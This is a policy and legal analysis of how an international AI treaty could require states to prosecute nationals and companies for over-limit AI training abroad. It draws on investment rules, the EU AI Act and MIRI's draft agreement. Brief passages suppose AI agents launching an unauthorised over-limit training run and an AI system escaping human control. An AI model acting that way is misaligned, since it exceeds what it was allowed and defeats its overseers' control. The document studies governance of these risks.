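Investment rules restrict what Americans may finance abroad. The Treasury Department's outbound investment programme (31 CFR part 850) covers investments by US persons in certain companies connected with China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. It took effect on 2 January 2025 under an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023.

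The rule bans some of these investments and requires investors to report others. For AI, it bans investment in a covered company that develops a system for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance. It also bans investment in the development of any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the system is trained mainly on biological sequence data. For less powerful systems, investors may only have to report the investment to the Treasury.

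The Treasury also covers foreign subsidiaries by placing a duty on their American parent companies, so the United States does not have to treat the subsidiaries as American. The parent must take all reasonable steps to prevent a foreign entity it controls from making an investment that the parent itself could not make. An American in a senior post at a foreign fund also may not knowingly direct it to make a prohibited investment.

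Congress wrote the programme into statute in the annual defence act that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. Part of that act, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, extends the programme to more countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to more technologies, including hypersonic systems. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to issue regulations. In the meantime, the 2025 regulations remain the basis of the programme.

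These laws would apply to an American company that set up a Chinese venture to train a very large model. But they would not generally stop an American engineer from taking a salaried job at an existing Chinese laboratory, because employment is not an investment.

### Senator Hawley's bill

On 29 January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would go further. The bill would bar US persons from conducting AI research and development in China or with certain organisations connected to China. It would also ban trade in AI technology between the two countries and American investment in Chinese AI.

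The research ban would apply even to work with no weapons purpose, so an American academic who worked on medical AI at a Chinese university might break the law. The press reported possible prison terms of up to twenty years, mainly for importing Chinese models, and fines of up to $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies.

The bill went to committee, and there is no sign that the Senate has voted on it. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Even if enacted, it would restrict work based on links to China rather than the danger of the system, so an American could still train an equally dangerous model in a third country for a firm with no Chinese connection.

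### The European Union's different test

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies mainly to those who supply or use AI in the European market. Article 2 covers providers that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It also covers companies outside the EU when their system's output is used in the EU.

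A Californian company that sells a model in France must therefore comply, even if its managers, engineers and computers are all in the United States. But the act does not apply to a French citizen who moves to California and trains a dangerous model there, if nobody offers or uses the model in Europe.

The act also excludes most research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Even its list of prohibited practices bans only selling or using certain systems, such as those that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but not building them. The main sanctions are fines, which for a prohibited practice can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU can collect these fines because the companies want access to its market, so it has much less power over a developer that never intends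 to sell there.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed recent proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out fifteen articles with commentary. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building such AI until it could be built safely.

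The draft would ban training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. The parties would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Four provisions oblige states to control private conduct.

| Article | What each state must do | Words on whom or where |
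| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Prohibit and prevent the development of superintelligence | "within their borders and jurisdictions" |
| IV | Not permit training above the limits | "any entity within its jurisdiction" |
| VIII | Prohibit and prevent banned research | "any entity within its jurisdiction" |
| IX | Impose penalties that deter restricted research | "domestic researchers and organizations" |

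The draft has no clause on nationals abroad. It covers companies because they are entities, but it does not define "jurisdiction" or explain how to decide which companies are within a state's jurisdiction.

The resulting uncertainty resembles the dispute over Article IV of the BWC. The better reading is that the text covers only conduct in places under a state's jurisdiction, and not conduct by its nationals elsewhere. The word "within" usually refers to a place, and "domestic researchers" more naturally means researchers working in the country than citizens who have left it. The phrase "borders and jurisdictions" gives some support to a broader reading that includes nationals abroad, since it suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond the border, but it could refer only to ships, aircraft and military bases. A state could therefore probably comply with a law that covered only its own territory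 and the other places under its jurisdiction.

#### Work divided between countries

Article VIII also forbids the parties to assist, encourage or share prohibited research. Its examples include funding, hosting, supervising or teaching such research and providing chips for it. As written, this binds states, but Scher and colleagues explain that they want each state to prevent the separate activities when several countries are involved, such as when a company in one country hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third.

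If all three countries had joined, each would have to stop the part of the work done on its territory. If only the company's home state had joined, that state would still have to stop the company from hiring, paying or supervising the employee from its headquarters. The draft would therefore cover many projects abroad that are run from a member state, but it would not clearly cover an engineer who resigned, moved to a country outside the agreement and did the work there with local funding.

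#### What the draft relies on instead

Scher and colleagues would try to keep such an engineer from getting enough computing hardware to do the work. Parties would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They would also have to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Training on 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit, so a lone engineer with a few chips would make slow progress, at least with 2025 methods.

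The draft would also make it easier to notice who had left. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked on restricted subjects, with a central technical body coordinating, and the parties could monitor those people's employment. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Monitoring that many people is feasible, but the draft does not oblige their home states to prosecute those who resume the work abroad.

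If a country outside the agreement let dangerous work continue, the parties could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, Article XII would permit cyber sabotage of the hardware or military strikes on it. The draft does not, however, require parties to criminally charge their own citizens who work in a foreign data centre.

Scher and colleagues drew on the CWC for short-notice inspections, dispute settlement and withdrawal, and cited the American law implementing it as a precedent for restricting private industry. They did not include a counterpart to the CWC's nationality clause. In a footnote, they suggest that states might explore treating a researcher's deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. That could expose the researcher to prosecution in countries that claim universal jurisdiction over such crimes, but the suggestion is not part of the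 draft's text.

The proposal has no official standing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and drew on the CWC and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments have not used either text as a basis for negotiation.

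### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Early signatories included the United States, Britain and the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council members.

The convention does not ban the development of any kind of AI. It requires parties to ensure that activities in the "lifecycle" of AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These duties apply directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each party must address the risks either by applying the convention's obligations or by taking other appropriate measures.

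The convention does not require parties to create criminal offences or extend their law to nationals abroad. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. A state can therefore comply while its citizens train any model abroad, and in most cases at home.

### Where diplomacy stands

No government has disclosed negotiations on a treaty that would ban AI development. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, and President Trump has publicly rejected international regulation of AI.

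In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. None of these measures would require either country to prohibit any conduct or prosecute anyone.

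Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump told the other leaders the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. But China's recent proposals have mainly been about sharing AI, such as an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies and help for developing countries.

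Bessent said on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This was the most specific result announced after the meeting. The agreement would limit how governments use AI, but not who may develop it or where.

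The United States has preferred voluntary commitments at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is not legally enforceable, so breaking it would not be an offence in the United States or anywhere else.

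Trump and Xi may meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes the consultant George Chen, who expects progress to be easier on farm trade than on AI or chip export controls.

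## Whether an AI treaty could oblige states to prosecute their firms' work overseas

Governments could lawfully put a nationality clause in an AI treaty and extend it to companies. If they had already agreed to ban some kinds of AI development, many would probably pass the laws the clause required. Judging by the record on foreign bribery, far fewer would enforce those laws against their own leading firms.

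### What international law permits

International law already lets a state punish its nationals for what they do abroad, so a treaty can require states to do so. A state needs the consent of the country where the conduct occurred only to investigate or arrest someone there.

Covering companies would raise few extra legal problems if the treaty applied only to those with a clear link to the state. The Terrorist Financing Convention already requires its parties to be able to hold companies organised under their laws liable. Britain applies its weapons bans to British companies abroad and uses the same test for sanctions. Better Regulation's *Extra-territorial application* reproduces the provision, under which British sanctions can restrict conduct outside the United Kingdom only by UK nationals and bodies formed under UK law. A clause that bound foreign subsidiaries directly would raise the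 same objections as in the dispute over the Soviet gas pipeline, but requiring parent companies to control their subsidiaries would largely avoid them.

The nationality link has to exist when the person acts. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Extraterritorial Jurisdiction over Dual Use Nuclear Commodity Smuggling and International Law*, a state that has custody of a defendant still cannot apply its law to conduct it had no power to regulate at the time. On that view, the clause would not cover an engineer who trained a prohibited model and later became a citizen of a State Party.

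*Extraterritoriality's Empire*, a law journal article, argues that laws on conduct abroad violate a people's right to self-determination when they impose norms that the people have not freely endorsed. This objection is weaker against a nationality clause than against most such laws, because the clause applies to the country's own citizens, who can usually vote on it. It is stronger against jurisdiction based on the victim's nationality. Lawfare, an American legal publication, criticised the UN cybercrime treaty for authorising that kind of jurisdiction, because states could use it to target foreigners abroad. An AI treaty could omit it, since the offence would be complete before anyone was harmed.

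### Whether states would pass the laws

About two-thirds of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have fully extended their criminal law to nationals abroad. An AI treaty might need fewer countries to do this, because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Laws in those two countries and a few others would cover most of the firms that could train the largest models.

A ban on AI development would cost governments much more than the ban on chemical weapons did, because training large models is a valuable business. Most of that cost would come from the ban itself rather than from extending it to companies' work overseas. A government that has stopped its companies from training such models at home gains little by letting them do it abroad, since the jobs would go elsewhere and it would have less control over the result. States that accept the ban would therefore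 give up fairly little more by accepting a nationality clause.

*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, published by the American policy institute CEPA, argues that each additional participant makes an AI agreement harder to reach, and that no agreement is possible without the leaders of the major nuclear powers. A nationality clause is most useful in a treaty among a few states, because many countries would be outside it.

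An AI treaty would need binding wording to oblige states to prosecute their firms' work overseas. In the White House Accord of September 2026, the companies wrote that they "believe each company should implement" certain controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment noted that government lawyers would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could show a breach. The BWC Review Conferences' request that states cover their nationals' conduct abroad has a similar weakness.

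### Whether states would prosecute

Foreign bribery is a better guide than chemical weapons to how states would enforce an AI treaty, because the offender is often a company that its government wants to succeed. Many parties to the OECD convention have rarely or never punished foreign bribery, and even the United States paused enforcement in 2025. An AI treaty would probably produce even fewer cases, each against a firm more important to its government. Prosecutors would find it easier to charge a small company or an engineer who had moved abroad.

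States may enforce a duty to prosecute their firms' AI work overseas better than they enforce bans on foreign bribery, because they would have their own reason to stop the work. Most of the harm from a bribe falls on the country whose official took it, but a dangerous AI system that escaped human control would put the developer's home state at risk wherever the data centre stood. This reason depends on the government believing in the danger, and its belief could weaken if a company promised a military or economic lead.

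### An illustrative clause

The following text is this reference's own illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> 1. Each State Party shall make it an offence to train an AI model with more computing operations than the Annex allows, unless the treaty body has authorised the training. All operations used to train a model count towards this limit, including those in later training and in training divided among several sites or companies.
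> 2. Each State Party shall apply this offence to conduct anywhere by a person who, at the time of the conduct, is (a) its national, (b) a resident of its territory, or (c) a legal person incorporated under its law or centrally managed on its territory.
> 3. A person commits the offence by carrying out or directing the training, knowing that it will exceed the limit or consciously disregarding a substantial risk that it will.
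> 4. A person who knowingly assists, finances or recruits for the training also commits the offence, even if the State Party's law does not apply to those who carry it out. A person who promptly reports the training to the authorities has a defence.
> 5. A legal person is liable if someone who manages it commits the offence in that role, or if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent prohibited training by an entity or AI system that it controls. Sanctions on legal persons may be criminal or non-criminal, but shall be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.
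> 6. A State Party that finds a suspect on its territory shall extradite the suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Economic interests and the identity of the company shall not influence the decision.
> 7. Each State Party shall report every year on the credible allegations it received, the investigations it opened and the result of each case.

Paragraph 1 prohibits the training itself, so a prosecutor need not wait for anyone to use the model. The rule on counting operations together stops a company from splitting one large project into several small ones.

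Paragraph 2 covers companies and residents, whom the CWC's nationality clause leaves out. Residence matters because AI companies employ many foreigners, and the American rule on "US persons" already covers permanent residents. The central management test covers a company that registers in a country where it does no real business. If a firm is incorporated in one State Party and managed in another, both states must have a law that covers it.

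Paragraph 3 of the illustrative clause requires at least awareness of a substantial risk, a mental element that falls between those of existing weapons laws. The American statutes require knowledge, while Germany also punishes negligence. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act, as reproduced in a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper, gives the accused a defence if they neither knew nor suspected that an object was a chemical weapon and had no reason to suspect it. That standard would be harsh on a junior engineer who sees only part of a project.

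The same British act has a second defence, for a person who did know or suspect but took all reasonable steps to tell the authorities as soon as practicable. Paragraph 4 adapts this defence, so an engineer who discovers what an employer is doing has a strong reason to report it quickly.

Paragraph 4 also closes the loophole that Britain found in its law on helping foreigners. Under the British solution, described in Better Regulation's *Assisting or inducing certain weapons-related acts overseas* (2001), the helper is guilty if the foreigner's act would have been an offence had a UK person done it.

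In paragraph 5, the rule on managers comes from the Terrorist Financing Convention, and the duty to prevent the offence follows British and Australian bribery law. Paragraph 6 combines the Harvard Sussex draft's duty to extradite or prosecute with the OECD convention's rule against favouring national companies. Paragraph 7 includes a request for case figures, which are not collected under either weapons convention.

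### The clause applied to five cases

Territorial jurisdiction already covers much AI work abroad, because people can direct it from their home state. In the table, the home state is a State Party and the training exceeds the limit.

| Case | Territorial jurisdiction of the home state | What the clause adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An engineer works for a laboratory in a state outside the treaty | None over the work abroad | Covers the engineer, but not the employer |
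| A firm rents chips abroad and directs the training from home | Yes, over directing the training | Little, except for staff and subsidiaries abroad |
| A firm reincorporates in a state outside the treaty | Yes, over whatever its staff still do at home | Covers the firm while its central management stays |
| A foreign government employs nationals on its own project | None over the work abroad | Covers the nationals, subject to immunity |
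| AI agents do most of the work abroad | Yes, if someone at home set the task | Covers a firm that failed to control its agents |

The nationality clause is most necessary in the engineer's case. If she took the job while still at home, her state might charge her with agreeing to commit the offence, but otherwise only her nationality connects her to its law. The police could arrest her if she came home. Under paragraph 6, any other State Party she visited would have to extradite her or consider prosecuting her itself.

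A state already has territorial jurisdiction over a firm that directs training from home on chips rented abroad, if its statute makes directing the training part of the offence. If the statute punished only the operation of the chips, the firm could argue that the whole crime took place at the foreign data centre. The country with the data centre also has territorial jurisdiction if it has joined the treaty.

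Reincorporating abroad does little to help a firm escape jurisdiction if its executives and engineers stay in the home state. If they leave too, the home state loses jurisdiction over the company and keeps it only over employees who are its nationals. A firm might also train the model first and then merge into a foreign company. The old company would have committed the offence, but in some legal systems its liability may end when it ceases to exist, so a national law should make the successor liable.

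A treaty clause requiring states to prosecute their nationals for prohibited work abroad would be weakest against state-backed projects. A government that runs such a project has broken the treaty and will not prosecute its own staff. If it hires a foreign engineer, she may claim immunity for official acts, and her home state may hesitate to provoke a powerful country. A private contractor would have a weaker claim to immunity than a government employee.

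#### Work done by AI agents

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Suppose a manager tells a group of agents to improve a company's model, and the agents rent computing power in another country and start a training run above the limit. The agents are neither natural nor legal persons, so the clause cannot make them defendants.

*How to Count AIs* explains why it may be difficult to identify the agent responsible. An agent can copy itself, split or merge with others, and what looks like one agent is often several instances based on different models. The illustrative clause avoids much of this problem because liability depends on which person or company controlled the agents. A prosecutor could establish who controlled them from the account that paid for the chips and the instructions the agents received.

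The manager's state of mind would be harder to prove, because the manager may never have thought about the size of the run. The company might still be liable under paragraph 5 if it gave agents the means to buy computing power without setting a limit. *Treaty-Following AI* explores whether developers could build agents that comply with treaties. If they could, using such agents might become one of the reasonable steps the law requires.

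More automation would make nationality jurisdiction over individuals less useful. A project that once needed hundreds of engineers might need five, and a company could choose all five from countries outside the treaty. Enforcement would then have to rely mainly on the rules on companies and computing power.

### How to define the offence

The CWC defines its offence by purpose and a list of chemicals. An AI treaty could instead use the amount of computing used in training, what the model can do, or what the developer intends, but each test has a serious weakness.

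#### Training compute

Computing operations can be counted, and governments have already used them in regulation. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations presents a systemic risk, and an American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Those thresholds trigger duties on developers. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24, a hundredth of the American figure.

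Developers can get a more capable model without crossing such a threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer can further train a smaller existing model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or use more computing power each time the finished model runs. *Beyond Training* adds that none of the existing thresholds it examined covers computing used to run a model.

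Fine-tuning, or further training, is especially hard to control. It typically uses less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Scher and colleagues would therefore set a stricter limit of 10^23 operations for fine-tuning models that existed before the agreement. But 1 per cent of 10^25 is 10^23, so fine-tuning one of today's large models could often stay within even that limit.

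A fixed limit also becomes less strict as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations now would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and the ban would no longer cover it.

The treaty body could lower the limit, but criminal law needs more stability than regulation does. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk. A court could not fairly convict an engineer for continuing a run that was lawful when it began if she had no chance to learn of the change. The treaty could require such runs to stop immediately but apply criminal penalties only after public notice. National laws would also have to refer to the treaty's current limit,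 or they would fall behind it, as many countries' lists of chemicals did after 2019.

#### Capability and intended use

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. The largest AI companies define dangerous capabilities in their safety policies and test their models for them. A criminal ban on training a model with those capabilities would leave developers unsure whether they were committing a crime until they had trained and tested the model, and it might discourage testing. Capability works better as a trigger for a later duty, such as stopping work and reporting the result.

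An offence defined by intended use would resemble the CWC's purpose test, and at present it might be easy to prove against some developers. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* quotes Sam Altman describing OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". Executives would stop making such statements if that aim became a crime. The same model can write software, design drugs or help with further AI research, so its purpose may be hard to infer from its design.

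The draft by Scher and colleagues presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. This presumption may be reasonable when states judge one another's compliance, but a criminal court should not convict a person of an aim that the prosecution has not proved.

The best solution is probably two offences, much as in the OPCW's sample laws. Unauthorised training above the limit would be a crime whatever its purpose, like making a Schedule 1 chemical in a state outside the CWC. A second offence, with a longer sentence, would require proof that the accused intended to build superintelligence. It could also apply to training below the limit, which a purely numerical rule would not cover.

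### What a prosecutor would have to prove

For the basic offence, the prosecution would have to prove that the training exceeded the limit, that nobody had authorised it, that the accused had the required link to the state, and that they knew or disregarded the risk. Public records should settle authorisation and nationality in most cases. The amount of computing and the accused's knowledge would be harder to prove.

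An expert witness can estimate how much computation a training run used by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity used, and the length of the run. Scher and colleagues assume half capacity in their estimate for 16 chips. At that rate, 1,000 H100 chips would reach 10^24 operations in about twelve days.

The defence would probably dispute the estimated share of capacity used, because if the training used a quarter rather than half, the total would be halved. Lawyers could also dispute what counts as an operation, since chips perform more operations per second at lower precision. The draft agreement settles this by counting both the actual operations and their equivalent at a standard precision, and using the higher figure. Prosecutors would be wise to avoid cases close to the limit if they don't have the company's own logs.

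#### Evidence from inspections

Verifying that a country has no secret AI training runs is harder than proving that one company carried out a particular run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the first task into checking that declared work is what its operator claims, that declared computing clusters do nothing else, and that no undeclared clusters exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that it is hard to show that chips are not being used for large training runs, partly because developers can combine many small groups of chips.

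A prosecutor needs evidence of only one training run. Invoices, electricity records, saved copies of the model and messages between engineers could help, and one employee with the training logs might be enough. But if the data centre is in a state outside the treaty, inspectors have no right to enter and the local authorities need not assist.

Even evidence that inspectors have seen may not reach a court. To protect commercial and state secrets, the draft by Scher and colleagues forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from a training facility. A treaty with a criminal offence would need an exception, such as letting inspectors take a sealed copy that only a judge could release.

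Training divided among many sites would be the hardest to prove, because each site might hold too few chips to break the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that internet providers could look for data transfer patterns that might indicate such training, though skilled operators might be able to disguise them. It also suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, reducing their permitted size, or assigning the search to intelligence agencies. Transfer records could help a prosecutor show that several sites were training one model, but intelligence agencies often refuse to let their material be used in open court.

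### Objections and replies

#### States would protect their leading firms

This is the strongest objection, and the bribery record supports it. It would be especially strong against the draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives the United States and China each a veto over the technical body's decisions. Either country could block an official finding that it had failed to prosecute one of its own companies.

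Reciprocity would give states some reason to prosecute their own firms. American and Chinese officials would watch for each other's firms working abroad, and if either government ignored a clear case, it would risk the other's compliance. Executives would also face arrest in other States Parties. Countries without leading AI firms could apply commercial pressure. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on safety testing and independent audits. These countries could add a condition that a company's home state prosecutes prohibited work.

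These measures would give a government more to lose by protecting its company, but one that valued the company's lead highly enough could still do so, however the nationality clause was worded.

#### Engineers would change nationality

The clause does not cover an engineer who gives up her citizenship before starting work, unless she still lives in a State Party. Some would do this, especially if they already had a second passport or stood to earn a very large salary. For most people it is a drastic step that may take away their right to live near their families. Many countries do not let citizens renounce their nationality if they have no other.

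Americans who renounce their citizenship may also lose access to technology. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company had to disable both. An American who renounced citizenship would be a foreign national under a similar rule.

A State Party could not use nationality jurisdiction to punish former citizens for what they do after losing their citizenship, because the person must be a national at the time of the act. It could punish what they did while still citizens, such as recruiting colleagues or agreeing to carry out the training.

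#### The work would move outside the treaty

Some AI work would move to havens outside the treaty, and a nationality clause exists largely for that reason. The clause applies to the treaty states' nationals whom a haven would need to recruit, but it cannot stop a haven from using its own citizens or those of other countries outside the treaty. The remaining obstacles to those people's work are the supply of chips and the loss of markets.

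A host country might also object that a foreign parliament is deciding what its residents may do. States Parties would have a stronger reply than they do for most laws on conduct abroad, because the treaty would address a danger that crosses borders. The host could also still allow anyone with no link to a State Party to do the work.

#### The offence would be too vague

A ban on research that would, in the words of Scher and colleagues, "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) is too vague for a criminal court. Experts could disagree about whether a new training method does that, and they might not find out for years. The illustrative clause avoids this problem by punishing only training above a published threshold.

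Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because better methods would eventually make dangerous training possible on ordinary computers. The precision of the illustrative clause would let an engineer work on those methods abroad without committing an offence. States could handle such research through licences and administrative penalties at home, and extend criminal law to it only when the treaty body had named a specific technique.

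#### Honest researchers would avoid useful work

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their draft would not restrict small training runs or research on applications such as medical diagnosis. It would also let the technical body exempt safety evaluations and other work it considers safe. Most university projects use far less computing power than the limit.

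The burden would fall mainly on researchers at large companies and on citizens of States Parties who work abroad, where an employer may know nothing about their home country's rules. A researcher should be able to ask the treaty body whether a project is lawful and rely on a written answer in any State Party. Some people would still turn down permitted work to be safe, and whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how dangerous the prohibited training is.

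### What the clause adds to chip controls

Most proposals for an AI treaty concentrate on chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight of these proposals and asked whether inspectors could keep monitored chips from prohibited use, track new chips, and find hidden ones. They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable as dangerous training needs fewer chips, but they expect finding hidden chips to become impracticable.

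Advanced AI chips are already difficult to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research organisation that located the facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large facilities, so governments could find more.

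Satellites can reliably detect data centres that hold about 10,000 H100 chips or more, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden facility with about 1,000 of these chips could pass the 10^24 limit in less than two weeks. It would still need people to buy the chips, install them and run the training, unless AI agents did most of the work. A nationality clause gives some of those people a reason to refuse the job, and the defence for prompt reporting gives others a reason to reveal the facility.

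Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers, but only two would monitor where researchers work. Koopmanschap and Barten list no duty to prosecute nationals for conduct abroad, but their study covers technical measures, not legal ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors and their families from retaliation, including criminal charges. That protection should not extend to someone who ran a prohibited project for years and reported it only when about to be arrested.

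The clause would supplement chip controls but could not replace them, because without those controls a haven could train prohibited models using only people the clause does not cover. If chip controls were also in force, such a project would need smuggled chips as well as willing engineers, and every supplier or recruiter with a link to a State Party would risk prosecution.

### Monitoring that does not rely on self-reporting

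The OPCW's figures depend on governments' own answers to a yes-or-no form, which does not capture conditions like Brazil's double criminality rule. To find such conditions, an AI treaty body could require the text of each law and have independent lawyers apply it to a standard set of cases, such as the five above.

The body could also follow individual cases. When inspectors found unexplained chips, or a whistleblower named a company, it would send a numbered referral to the home state. The state would have ninety days to report whether it had opened an investigation, and would later have to explain any decision to close the case. The body could publish the number of referrals and overdue answers for each country without revealing names or intelligence sources. This would distinguish a country with no referrals and no prosecutions from one that had received ten referrals and investigated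 none.

An AI treaty would have an advantage here over the CWC's system for checking national laws, because chip inspections would supply leads that did not come from the suspect's own government. Inspections would yield few leads about work in states outside the treaty, so the treaty body would need a way for engineers there to contact it directly.

Other parties should also review each country's record, on the model of the OECD's Working Group on Bribery. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from the powers, governance and known breaches of earlier agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. Reviewers of an AI treaty would also have to examine what national prosecutors did with the cases they received. The United States and China would have to accept such reviews of their own records,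 which may be harder to negotiate than the nationality clause.
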